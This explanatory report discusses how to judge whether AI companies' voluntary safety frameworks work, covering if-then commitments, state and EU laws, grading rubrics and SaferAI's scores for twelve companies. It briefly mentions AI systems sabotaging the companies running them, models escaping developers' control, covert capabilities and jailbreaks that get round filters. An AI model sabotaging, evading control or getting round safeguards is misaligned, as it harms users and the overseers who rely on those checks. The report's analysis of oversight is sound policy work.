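# How to evaluate whether voluntary AI safety frameworks are effective

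## What a voluntary safety framework contains

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or sabotaging the company running it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), frameworks usually cover evaluations for severe risks, information security, safeguards on deployment, and accountability practices.

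Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Most such frameworks centre on if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place". The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the promise takes effect. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, from a filter on harmful requests to protection against theft of the model. The conditional form is useful because people who disagree about how soon a model will be dangerous can still agree on what should happen if one is.

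### One commitment, from test result to launch

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, covers four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in positions of trust, and the automation of research, especially AI research. The choice of risks matters because a framework requires no action against a risk it leaves out. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, that the company gave no explanation.

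Under the commitment on known biological weapons in Anthropic's policy, a model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy it. The definition includes no numerical cutoff. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

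Suppose the company tests a new model for this ability. Such tests commonly include exam-style questions on laboratory work and trials in which novices draw up plans with and without the model's help. If the novices who had the model make far fewer mistakes, company staff must still judge whether that counts as significant help, and so whether the model has reached the threshold, because a person who writes a good plan may be unable to carry it out in a laboratory.

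If they judge that the model has reached the threshold, the second half of the commitment applies. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its "ASL-3 protections" (the letters stand for AI Safety Level, a tier of precautions from earlier versions of the policy). These include:

- classifiers, which are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content;
- access controls, so that trusted users, such as vetted researchers, can have exemptions from the filters;
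- continual searches for jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round the filters, through in-house attacks, cash rewards for outsiders and threat intelligence;
- security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, since a thief with a copy could run it with no filters at all.

The safeguards need testing as much as the model does. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The goal was for it to match or exceed the combined findings of all outside participants in the reward programmes Anthropic ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Anthropic set this goal, ran the comparison itself, and declared the goal met in October, ahead of its January 2027 target.

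Under the policy, these safeguards should support a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry. It firmly commits to the safeguards, but it only expects, and does not guarantee, that the remaining risk will meet the standard.

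The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it commits to itself is wider at the next threshold, novel weapons. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, and so produce something with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's Security Level 4 for such models, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic itself commits to protection at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of use, and to work to identify the most worrying threat pathways and brief policymakers on them.

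Anthropic's subject experts draft a risk assessment, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to deploy the model. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created as a check on its own governance. They need explicit approval from both only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. In this example, the safeguards work and the two officers are satisfied, so the model goes on sale. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its earlier commitment to pause, and Williams and Freund think it unclear whether the company would now stop if the safeguards were not ready.

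Outsiders learn about this mainly from system cards and risk reports. A system card is published with a particular model and describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that only its staff use. In it, the company must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument about sabotage in eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then lists ways the argument could be wrong. Because risk reports are not timed to model releases, Anthropic also promises a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already discussed publicly.

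A reader who has only one of these documents can easily be misled. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the company's threshold for automated AI research, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic stated in a share-offering document that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true. The system card concerned one model, while Anthropic based its determination that it had met the threshold on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because its definition of the threshold covers a doubling of the pace of AI progress that the company either observes or expects.

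### How frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI released a beta version of its own that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, a few days before the AI summit in Seoul.

At that summit sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The text has three stated outcomes:

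1. Companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks when they develop and deploy their most advanced models.
2. Companies are accountable for doing so safely, which includes assigning roles and resources and keeping to the commitments under the first outcome.
3. Companies' approaches are appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments.

The first outcome has the strongest language. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". The third outcome is looser still. A signatory must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess its models and its adherence to its framework, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying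 so.

Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve of the twenty with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Williams and Freund also counted twelve in March 2026.

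### What the law requires and what it leaves to the company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires the largest developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the law's heaviest obligations, including these, apply to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. The state's Attorney General enforces the law, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025). Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A system card can serve as that report, with redactions for trade secrets or security, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

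The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires developers to comply with their own safety frameworks. This makes some broken promises breaches of law, but each company still writes its own promises. The Act requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches a list of topics. It does not specify how much help with a weapon is too much or how strong a filter must be. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends this kind of law on the ground that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can keep up.

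New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the final, amended version in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments aligned the act with California's law. Both laws have the same size limits. Large developers must publish a framework, implement it and review it at least once a year. The framework must address subjects including risk assessment, deployment decisions, outside evaluation and the security of model weights, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The state has already opened a registration portal, and a new centre at Binghamton University will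 help it review the frameworks that companies submit, so New York may assess their content more closely than the statute alone suggests. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and also requires independent audits.

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains what those duties involve. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter agrees to write a framework and to send regulators reports on its models. Williams and Freund find these reports broadly similar in content to Anthropic's risk reports. The Act's original timetable gave the European Commission power to fine companies with systemic-risk models from August 2026.

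Congress could still override the US state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that no federal statute had done so as of 29 November 2026, though a presidential order of December 2025 had set up a task force to challenge the laws in court. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors is now rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive.

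The legal deadlines seem to have had some effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the dates approached, but that these still have "weak teeth". Anthropic calls its well-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles its statutory duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaching the Responsible Scaling Policy is therefore not automatically a breach of the law, so an evaluator has to know which document a given promise comes from.

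### Why frameworks are hard to judge

The events that frameworks are meant to prevent are rare, so their absence is weak evidence that a framework works. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological catastrophe were 1 per cent without a framework and 0.5 per cent with one, the chance of five years passing without a catastrophe would be about 95 per cent without the framework and 97.5 per cent with it. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be little help in telling whether the framework had halved the risk or done nothing.

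Evaluators must look at tests, safeguards and decisions, and the company holds most of the evidence about these. Anthropic, for example, shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees but chooses what to remove from the public version. The company also has a stake in the findings. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued for rewriting its policy partly because the old text gave it a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, since doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which studied twelve frameworks, also found commitments so vague that it is hard to determine whether companies have kept them.

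The text of a framework also changes. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. The August risk report has a section on the thresholds Anthropic had changed since the previous report, including the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is sensible, because nobody in 2023 could have written good rules for the models of 2026. But a launch that would have broken one version may comply with the next, so anyone judging whether a company kept its word has to name the version in force on the day of the decision.

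## Three meanings of "effective" and how to choose between them

People who call a safety framework effective may mean that it convinced outsiders, that the company followed it, or that it made the company's models safer. Any one of these can be true without the others, so an evaluator needs a separate test for each and needs to know in advance what would count as failure.

### The three tests

Persuasion is the degree to which the framework leads outsiders to trust the company, copy the framework or write it into law. The framework has failed this test if the people the company hoped to convince have read it and not changed what they do, so rivals publish nothing similar, legislators take nothing from it, and customers run the same checks as before. It has also failed if those people changed course for another reason, such as a government's request. Evaluators need to assess each audience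 separately, because legislators may copy a framework that security researchers think is worthless.

Adherence is how far the company does what the version in force requires. One documented case is enough to show that it failed to meet a commitment. For example, the framework required a filter before launch, and the company launched the model a week before it switched the filter on. One failure is weak evidence about the company's other commitments, so it makes sense to record adherence to each one separately. If a company commits to consider a pause "as appropriate", no event would show that it broke the commitment, and an evaluator should mark it as untestable, not as kept.

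Safety effect is the difference between the risk the company's systems would pose without the framework and the risk they pose with it. It is zero if the company would have had the same safeguards anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the framework, so any evidence that it failed is indirect. For example, the company may have planned the safeguards before it wrote the framework, or similar companies with no framework may have equally strong filters. The effect can also be negative if the framework draws staff away from more useful work.

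Adequacy is different from safety effect, though people often confuse the two. A framework is adequate if following it in full would keep risk acceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the acceptable yearly chance of a catastrophe from one company's models is 1 in 1,000, and that the chance without a framework would be 10 in 1,000. Company A follows a framework that reduces the chance to 4 in 1,000. This removes more than half the risk, but the framework is still inadequate. Company B starts with the same risk and writes a framework that would reduce the chance to 0.5 in 1,000, but then ignores it, so its framework is adequate and has no safety effect.

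### A rubric for grading frameworks

When only four companies had published AI safety frameworks, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a way for outsiders to judge them. The rubric has three categories, seven criteria and 21 indicators.

| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility: would the framework, if followed, keep risk acceptable? | Clear causal pathways from its measures to acceptable risk; empirical evidence for them; expert agreement |
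| Effectiveness | Robustness: does it allow for uncertainty? | Safety margins; overlapping methods; stress tests; regular revision |
| Adherence | Feasibility: how hard are the commitments to meet? | Inherent difficulty; the company's competence; resources committed |
| Adherence | Compliance: how likely is the company to comply? | Clear ownership; incentives for staff; monitoring; oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment: can the responsible staff do the job? | Access to resources; autonomy |
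| Assurance | Transparency: can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clarity; comprehensiveness; stated rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny: do third parties examine the framework? | Expert review; audits of implementation |

Graders give each criterion a mark from A to F based on how fully the framework satisfies it, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A company could copy every current best practice and still earn a poor mark for credibility, because industry practice does not set the standard. Alaga and colleagues allow that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe.

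They suggest three ways to do the grading. In a survey, independent experts mark each criterion and give reasons, and the organisers report the average and the spread. More than 20 participants would be preferable, but few people have the expertise. A Delphi study begins with the same survey. The experts then see one another's marks and anonymous summaries of the reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and may change their minds. This takes longer, and participants may defer to the most eminent person instead of following the best argument.

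An audit gives graders access to confidential documents and staff, and they may also watch safety tests. It costs more and depends on the company's cooperation, but it is by far the best of the three for the adherence criteria. Experts answering a survey must rely mostly on the company's own account to judge, for example, whether its safety staff have enough autonomy.

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would deserve no praise even if it had an A for everything else. For those who still want one, they suggest a possible formula that multiplies the weighted scores for the three categories, so a very low score in one sharply lowers the total. However, the weights don't affect how companies rank, because they scale every company's total by the same factor.

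The rubric's terms need translating before they are used alongside the three tests. Alaga and colleagues use "effectiveness" to mean adequacy. Their definition includes the words "if adhered to", so graders can award the mark before the company has done anything. Their adherence category is mostly a forecast of whether a company will keep its promises. Clear ownership and good incentives make that more likely, but a company could earn top marks for both and still break a promise soon afterwards.

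Assurance also differs from persuasion, because it is evidence that gives outsiders good reason for confidence whether or not they feel any. A careful audit that nobody reads still provides assurance. Frameworks have already persuaded lawmakers without providing much assurance. California and New York wrote them into law, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes outside checks on compliance as limited, partly because no standardised external audits exist.

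No category in the rubric covers whether a framework makes models safer than they would otherwise have been. Straight A's would mean only that the plan is sound, that the company will probably follow it, and that outsiders can check.

### What the authors of frameworks wanted

When it released version 3.0 of its policy in February, Anthropic (2026) listed four ways in which it had hoped the original would work:

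- **An internal forcing function.** Staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for training and launching models, and so build them faster. This is a claim about safety effect.
- **A race to the top.** Other companies would introduce similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws. This is persuasion.
- **Consensus about risks.** When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to act. This is persuasion too, though the aim is to convince people of a danger and not to win their trust.
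- **Looking to the future.** Some later safeguards would be too hard for one company alone. Anthropic hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would help. This again depends on persuasion.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, gives three goals that largely overlap with these meanings. He wanted frameworks to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, which belongs under safety effect. He also wanted them to serve as a testbed for practices that regulators could later require, and to build common knowledge about risks and remedies. Both belong under persuasion, although the testbed also needs adherence, since regulators learn little about whether a practice is feasible if no company carries it out.

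Neither list includes adherence as a goal in its own right. Karnofsky thinks companies feel pressure because it is embarrassing to miss a standard they have publicly set, and that this works even if the commitments are not ironclad. He adds that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal.

That need not stop an evaluator from applying the adherence test. Both accounts date from 2026, when Anthropic was dropping its commitment to pause, although METR's original 2023 proposal already described an escape clause for companies whose rivals pressed ahead. Anthropic had also described its policy as "a first-of-its-kind public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and Karnofsky concedes that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. People who relied on that commitment have good reason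 to ask whether the company kept it.

How severely to judge vague wording depends on the framework's purpose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* distinguishes frameworks that help a company learn to manage risk from those that let outsiders hold it to account. Flexible language may suit a company that is still learning, but it leaves a regulator with little to enforce. The twelve frameworks in that study looked better suited to learning.

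### Passing one test and failing another

Some companies outside AI have announced share buybacks without carrying them out. *Explaining institutional decoupling* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) studied large American corporations in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders were pressing them to show control over their managers. Many adopted programmes to buy back their own shares. Some carried them out, but at others the programme remained largely symbolic. If the announcement alone satisfied the critics, a symbolic programme was effective in the sense of persuasion but not adherence.

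A company can also follow a framework that achieves nothing. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the passages of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They found that it demands no evaluation of any risk and allows the chief executive to reject safeguards that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends. On this reading, OpenAI could comply fully with the framework without mitigating any risk.

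The argument that OpenAI's framework makes no demands rests partly on the framework being only a PDF file. The same is true of every voluntary policy, so this reasoning would imply that none of them makes demands. The chief executive's power to overrule the advisers is better evidence, though the framework also lets the board reverse a decision. Reading the text cannot show whether OpenAI ever used the discretion it gave itself.

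Anthropic's account of its biological-weapons safeguards fits the opposite pattern, in which a framework is useful inside the company but fails to convince outsiders. The company says its policy led it to develop stronger filters, which it switched on in May 2025 as a precaution. By then its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But it could not use the same tests to show that the risk was high, so it had what it calls a "weak external case" for action across the industry. Other companies did adopt similar frameworks, so persuasion failed only on that point.

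Finally, a company can make its models safer by breaking its framework. Suppose a framework requires fifty outside experts to attack the filters before each launch, but the company instead runs an automated system that finds every flaw the experts would have found and many more.

| Case | Persuasion | Adherence | Safety effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed but ignored: symbolic buyback programmes | Passed, if the critics were satisfied | Failed | None from the policy itself |
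| Followed but useless: OpenAI's 2025 framework, as Coggins and colleagues read it | Not tested | Possible in full | Possibly none |
| Useful but disbelieved: Anthropic's biological safeguards | Failed on the need for industry-wide action | Passed, by its own account | Passed, by its own account |
| Broken but safer: the invented automated test | Not tested | Failed | Passed |

### Why policies come apart from practice

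Sociologists have studied this kind of gap since the 1970s. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt policies and departments because society expects them to. Doing so gives an organisation legitimacy and a better chance of survival, whether or not the policy works. Enforcing the policy strictly might disrupt the work or expose its failings, so the organisation keeps the policy without making daily work follow it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

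They describe several symptoms. Goals become vague, and the organisation measures success by activity instead of results. In their example, hospitals "treat, not cure" patients. The organisation avoids collecting data on its performance, and inspections become ceremonial. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees take part because they find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to inspect.

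Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where methods are uncertain and results are hard to appraise, and both conditions apply fairly well to preventing rare AI catastrophes. An evaluator can look for signs of decoupling in a system card by checking whether it reports results, such as the share of attacks that got through, or only activities, such as experts attacking the model for two weeks.

The theory does not imply that every framework is a sham. Meyer and Rowan thought that shared confidence in a formal structure could be sincere, and could even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts. A gap between policy and practice does not prove an intention to deceive, either. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinationals, and found that such gaps could be either deliberate or unplanned when a company did not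 coordinate its responses centrally. A missed commitment at an AI company might likewise come from a decision by its leaders or from two teams that never spoke to each other.

Later literature distinguishes two gaps that correspond closely to the tests of adherence and safety effect. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, describe a gap between policy and practice, in which people do not do what the policy requires, and a gap between means and ends, in which they do it but it does not advance the goal. They consider the means–ends gap more common and more consequential. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) uses the same distinction to examine ethics work inside technology companies.

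Bromley and Powell expect organisations with a means–ends gap to become more complex internally, to reform themselves constantly and to divert resources from their core goals. Frequent revision, such as Anthropic's, is weak evidence of such a gap on its own, because an organisation that was honestly learning would also revise often.

Efforts to adhere to a framework can make it less effective at reducing risk. Karnofsky warns that staff who find a required safeguard unreasonable may focus on meeting its literal terms and lose sight of its purpose. He also worries that Anthropic's effort to prevent theft of its model weights, which its policy had encouraged, may have led it to neglect more ordinary security improvements. An evaluator who checks only adherence would miss these problems.

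### Which test to use

A regulator enforcing a law like California's needs to test adherence, because the law makes a company answerable for its own promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says fines can reach $1 million per violation, but that it remains unclear what counts as one. Promises that no event could break will be hard to enforce. Because a company can easily comply with a weak framework, a regulator deciding whether to seek stricter rules should also ask whether the frameworks are adequate and whether they have produced safeguards that companies would not otherwise have built.

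A customer, such as a hospital group putting a model into its own software, needs to know how safe the system is now. It can ignore the counterfactual half of the safety test, since a filter protects the hospital equally well whether the company built it in response to the framework, a law or bad press. Adherence becomes relevant if the contract runs for years, because the company's record is some guide to how it will treat future models.

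Employees are well placed to test adherence, since they may see breaches that no outsider could detect. Before acting on a breach, they need to know what protection they have. In the version of its policy covered by the twelve-framework study, Anthropic promised anonymous reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about that officer. Most of the other companies' frameworks offered much less. Someone deciding whether to take a safety job at a company is more concerned with safety effect, meaning whether the framework gets safeguards built that would otherwise lose out to other work.

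For a rival company, the right test depends on the decision it faces. If it is thinking of copying a safeguard, it needs evidence that the safeguard reduced risk, and at what cost. Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards when competitors are less careful, and a company with such a clause needs to know what its competitors are doing. If it wrongly assumes they are breaking their promises, it may weaken its own safeguards, which lowers the baseline for every other company with a similar clause. Persuasion matters to a rival mainly because it helps predict future obligations. If legislators are taking up another company's framework, the rival may soon have to follow something like it.

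## Grading the text of a framework

Most outsiders who judge a framework start with its text, because they can read it without the company's help. A careful reader can tell whether each promise is testable, meaning that some possible event would show the company had broken it. The text also gives partial evidence of whether the framework is adequate, since the reader can see which thresholds and safeguards the company chose and what reasons it gave.

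### Turning a promise into a checkable statement

Here are two invented versions of the same promise:

- **Vague:** "If a model provides meaningful help with biological weapons, we may consider additional safeguards as appropriate."
- **Precise:** "If novices using a model complete at least 20 per cent more steps of our test protocol than novices using a search engine, the head of safeguards will install a filter that blocks at least 99 per cent of the attacks in an outside team's test. This will happen before any customer gets access, and we will publish the team's results within 30 days of launch."

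| Element | Vague version | Precise version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Meaningful help", with no measure | 20 per cent more steps than the search-engine group |
| Action | Considering safeguards | A filter that blocks 99 per cent of test attacks |
| Responsible person | None | The head of safeguards |
| Deadline | None | Before any customer gets access |
| Evidence | None | The outside team's published results |

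The company could not break the vague promise. It would have kept its word even if staff discussed safeguards for five minutes and chose none. It would break the precise promise if it gave customers access before the filter was running, if the filter blocked only 95 per cent of the attacks, or if day 31 passed with no published results.

The first thing to check in a promise is the verb. "Will" creates an obligation, while "may", "aims to" and "expects to" do not. The next step is to search the whole document for the five elements, because a company may define a term many pages away from the promise that uses it. The deadline may need several dates, since METR lists the timing of evaluations as a common element of frameworks, with tests during training, before deployment and after it.

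Next, the grader completes the sentence "The company will have broken this promise if...". If that takes a number or date the company never gave, the grader records the gap and marks that part of the promise as untestable, because filling the gap would mean testing the grader's guess instead of the company's promise.

Small differences in wording can decide a framework's grade. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares successive versions of two companies' frameworks. In one version, Google DeepMind promised that it "will" update its safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, using attack tests and revised threat models. In the next, it "may" do so "if deemed necessary". An evaluator could ask to see the update under the first wording, but Google DeepMind could skip it under the second without breaking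 its commitment. Google DeepMind also once defined a threshold for automated AI research as a substantial acceleration, for example a doubling, from the rates of 2020–2024. The later text refers only to "historical rates", so a reader no longer knows what to measure or which period to use as the baseline.

Finally, readers should check for exceptions to a framework's promises. OpenAI's framework makes its leaders responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", so readers should treat its promises about safeguards as including the condition "unless our leaders accept the risk".

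### Judging adequacy on paper

A testable promise can still be inadequate. Suppose the filter in the precise example blocks exactly 99 per cent of attacks and each attempt has the same chance of getting through. An attacker who tried 1,000 times could expect about ten successes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much those ten answers would help and whether the company bans accounts that keep trying, neither of which the promise covers.

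Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, look for a chain of reasoning that would answer such questions. They adapt it from a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues, which draws on industries such as nuclear power and aviation:

1. The company states its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. An example is less than a 1 per cent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.
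2. It chooses a measurable sign of danger, usually a model's score on a test, and sets a threshold for it.
3. It sets a measurable standard for the safeguards required at that threshold, for example that fewer than 1 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeed.
4. It explains why safeguards of that standard would keep the risk from such a model within the tolerance.
5. It commits to stop development or deployment if it cannot meet the standard.

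The fourth step is the main evidence of adequacy. Without it, a reader can check whether the company met its own numbers but has no reason to think they are the right ones. Adequacy also depends on the list of risks, since a perfect chain for biological weapons does not protect against cyberattacks.

### The SaferAI study

In a study published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They published each of the 780 scores with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

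The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent. Zero means the framework does not mention the practice, 50 means it covers the practice moderately but with important gaps, and 100 means it meets the highest possible standard. One researcher gave the initial scores on three of the four dimensions, and another gave them on governance. Two more researchers then reviewed every score for consistency.

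The four dimensions carry equal weight. Risk identification covers how the company finds and models risks. Risk analysis covers how it turns its risk tolerance into thresholds and safeguard standards. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and later monitoring. Governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Company | Treatment | Governance | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
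| Anthropic | 41% | 49% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 38% | 35% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 20% | 15% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 12% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 25% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 23% | 21% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 5% | 16% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 8% | 10% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
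| Naver | 8% | 18% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 12% | 7% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | **21%** | **20%** | **17%** | **16%** | **18%** |

These scores are very low partly because the standard is deliberately high. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. The scores also apply only to particular versions of the frameworks. Anthropic's is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which the company has since rewritten.

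Some of the gaps are serious even by a more lenient standard. Nine companies scored zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. No company scored above 10 per cent for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, so the third step of the chain is almost entirely missing for those safeguards. The median score was 6 per cent for measures against loss of control, in which a model escapes its developers' control. In that area, the frameworks mostly describe research directions rather than safeguards.

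**Discretionary wording.** Stelling and colleagues score "we may consider" lower than "we will". Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether a model can go ahead. None scored above 50 per cent for committing to halt development when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25 per cent or less. The frameworks are therefore clearer about who decides than about what would require a halt. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

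Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility can be pragmatic when nobody knows which safeguards will work, and their results support this excuse in some areas. Amazon scored 74 per cent for its security measures, which fill nearly three pages and name particular encryption standards, while the best score for safeguards against misuse was 40 per cent. People who build filters for AI models have much less established practice to draw on than security teams, who have decades of it.

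Many of the frameworks lack provisions for risk oversight. Ignorance is a weaker excuse here, because banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for an executive risk officer, and only Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, scored above 25 per cent. Seven scored zero for internal audit. OpenAI and Naver each scored 90 per cent for a board committee that oversees risk, but no other company scored above 25 per cent on that measure.

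A promise of outside review may cover little. Anthropic committed to an outside compliance review about once a year, but the reviewer would assess only whether the company had followed procedure, not whether its safeguards worked. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

### What companies could score by copying one another

Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling", the score a framework would get if it matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion. In the newest version of the study, the ceiling is 54 per cent.

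The calculation takes the highest score on each criterion and then applies the usual weights. With three invented companies and three criteria, it looks like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Company A | Company B | Company C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable thresholds | 50% | 50 | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| Outside audit | 30% | 10 | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| Protection for staff who report problems | 20% | 25 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
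| **Weighted score** | | **33** | **35** | **30.5** | **65.5** |

The last figure is 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 75 + 0.2 × 90 = 65.5. No company scores above 35, but a company that copied A's thresholds, B's audit and C's staff protections would score almost twice as much.

In the real study, the ceiling is three times the median. Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores could therefore reflect companies' choices more than limits on what they can feasibly promise. The evidence for this is strongest in governance, where the ceiling is 75 per cent and the median is 20 per cent. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 39 per cent, so companies could not supply the missing chain of reasoning by copying one another.

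The 54 per cent is probably somewhat too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion tends to select those where the graders were too lenient. Also, 16 of the 65 highest scores come from companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Stelling and colleagues note that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

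### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses what companies do as well as what they write. Its July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. One domain covers safety frameworks and uses indicators that SaferAI developed. The others cover risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

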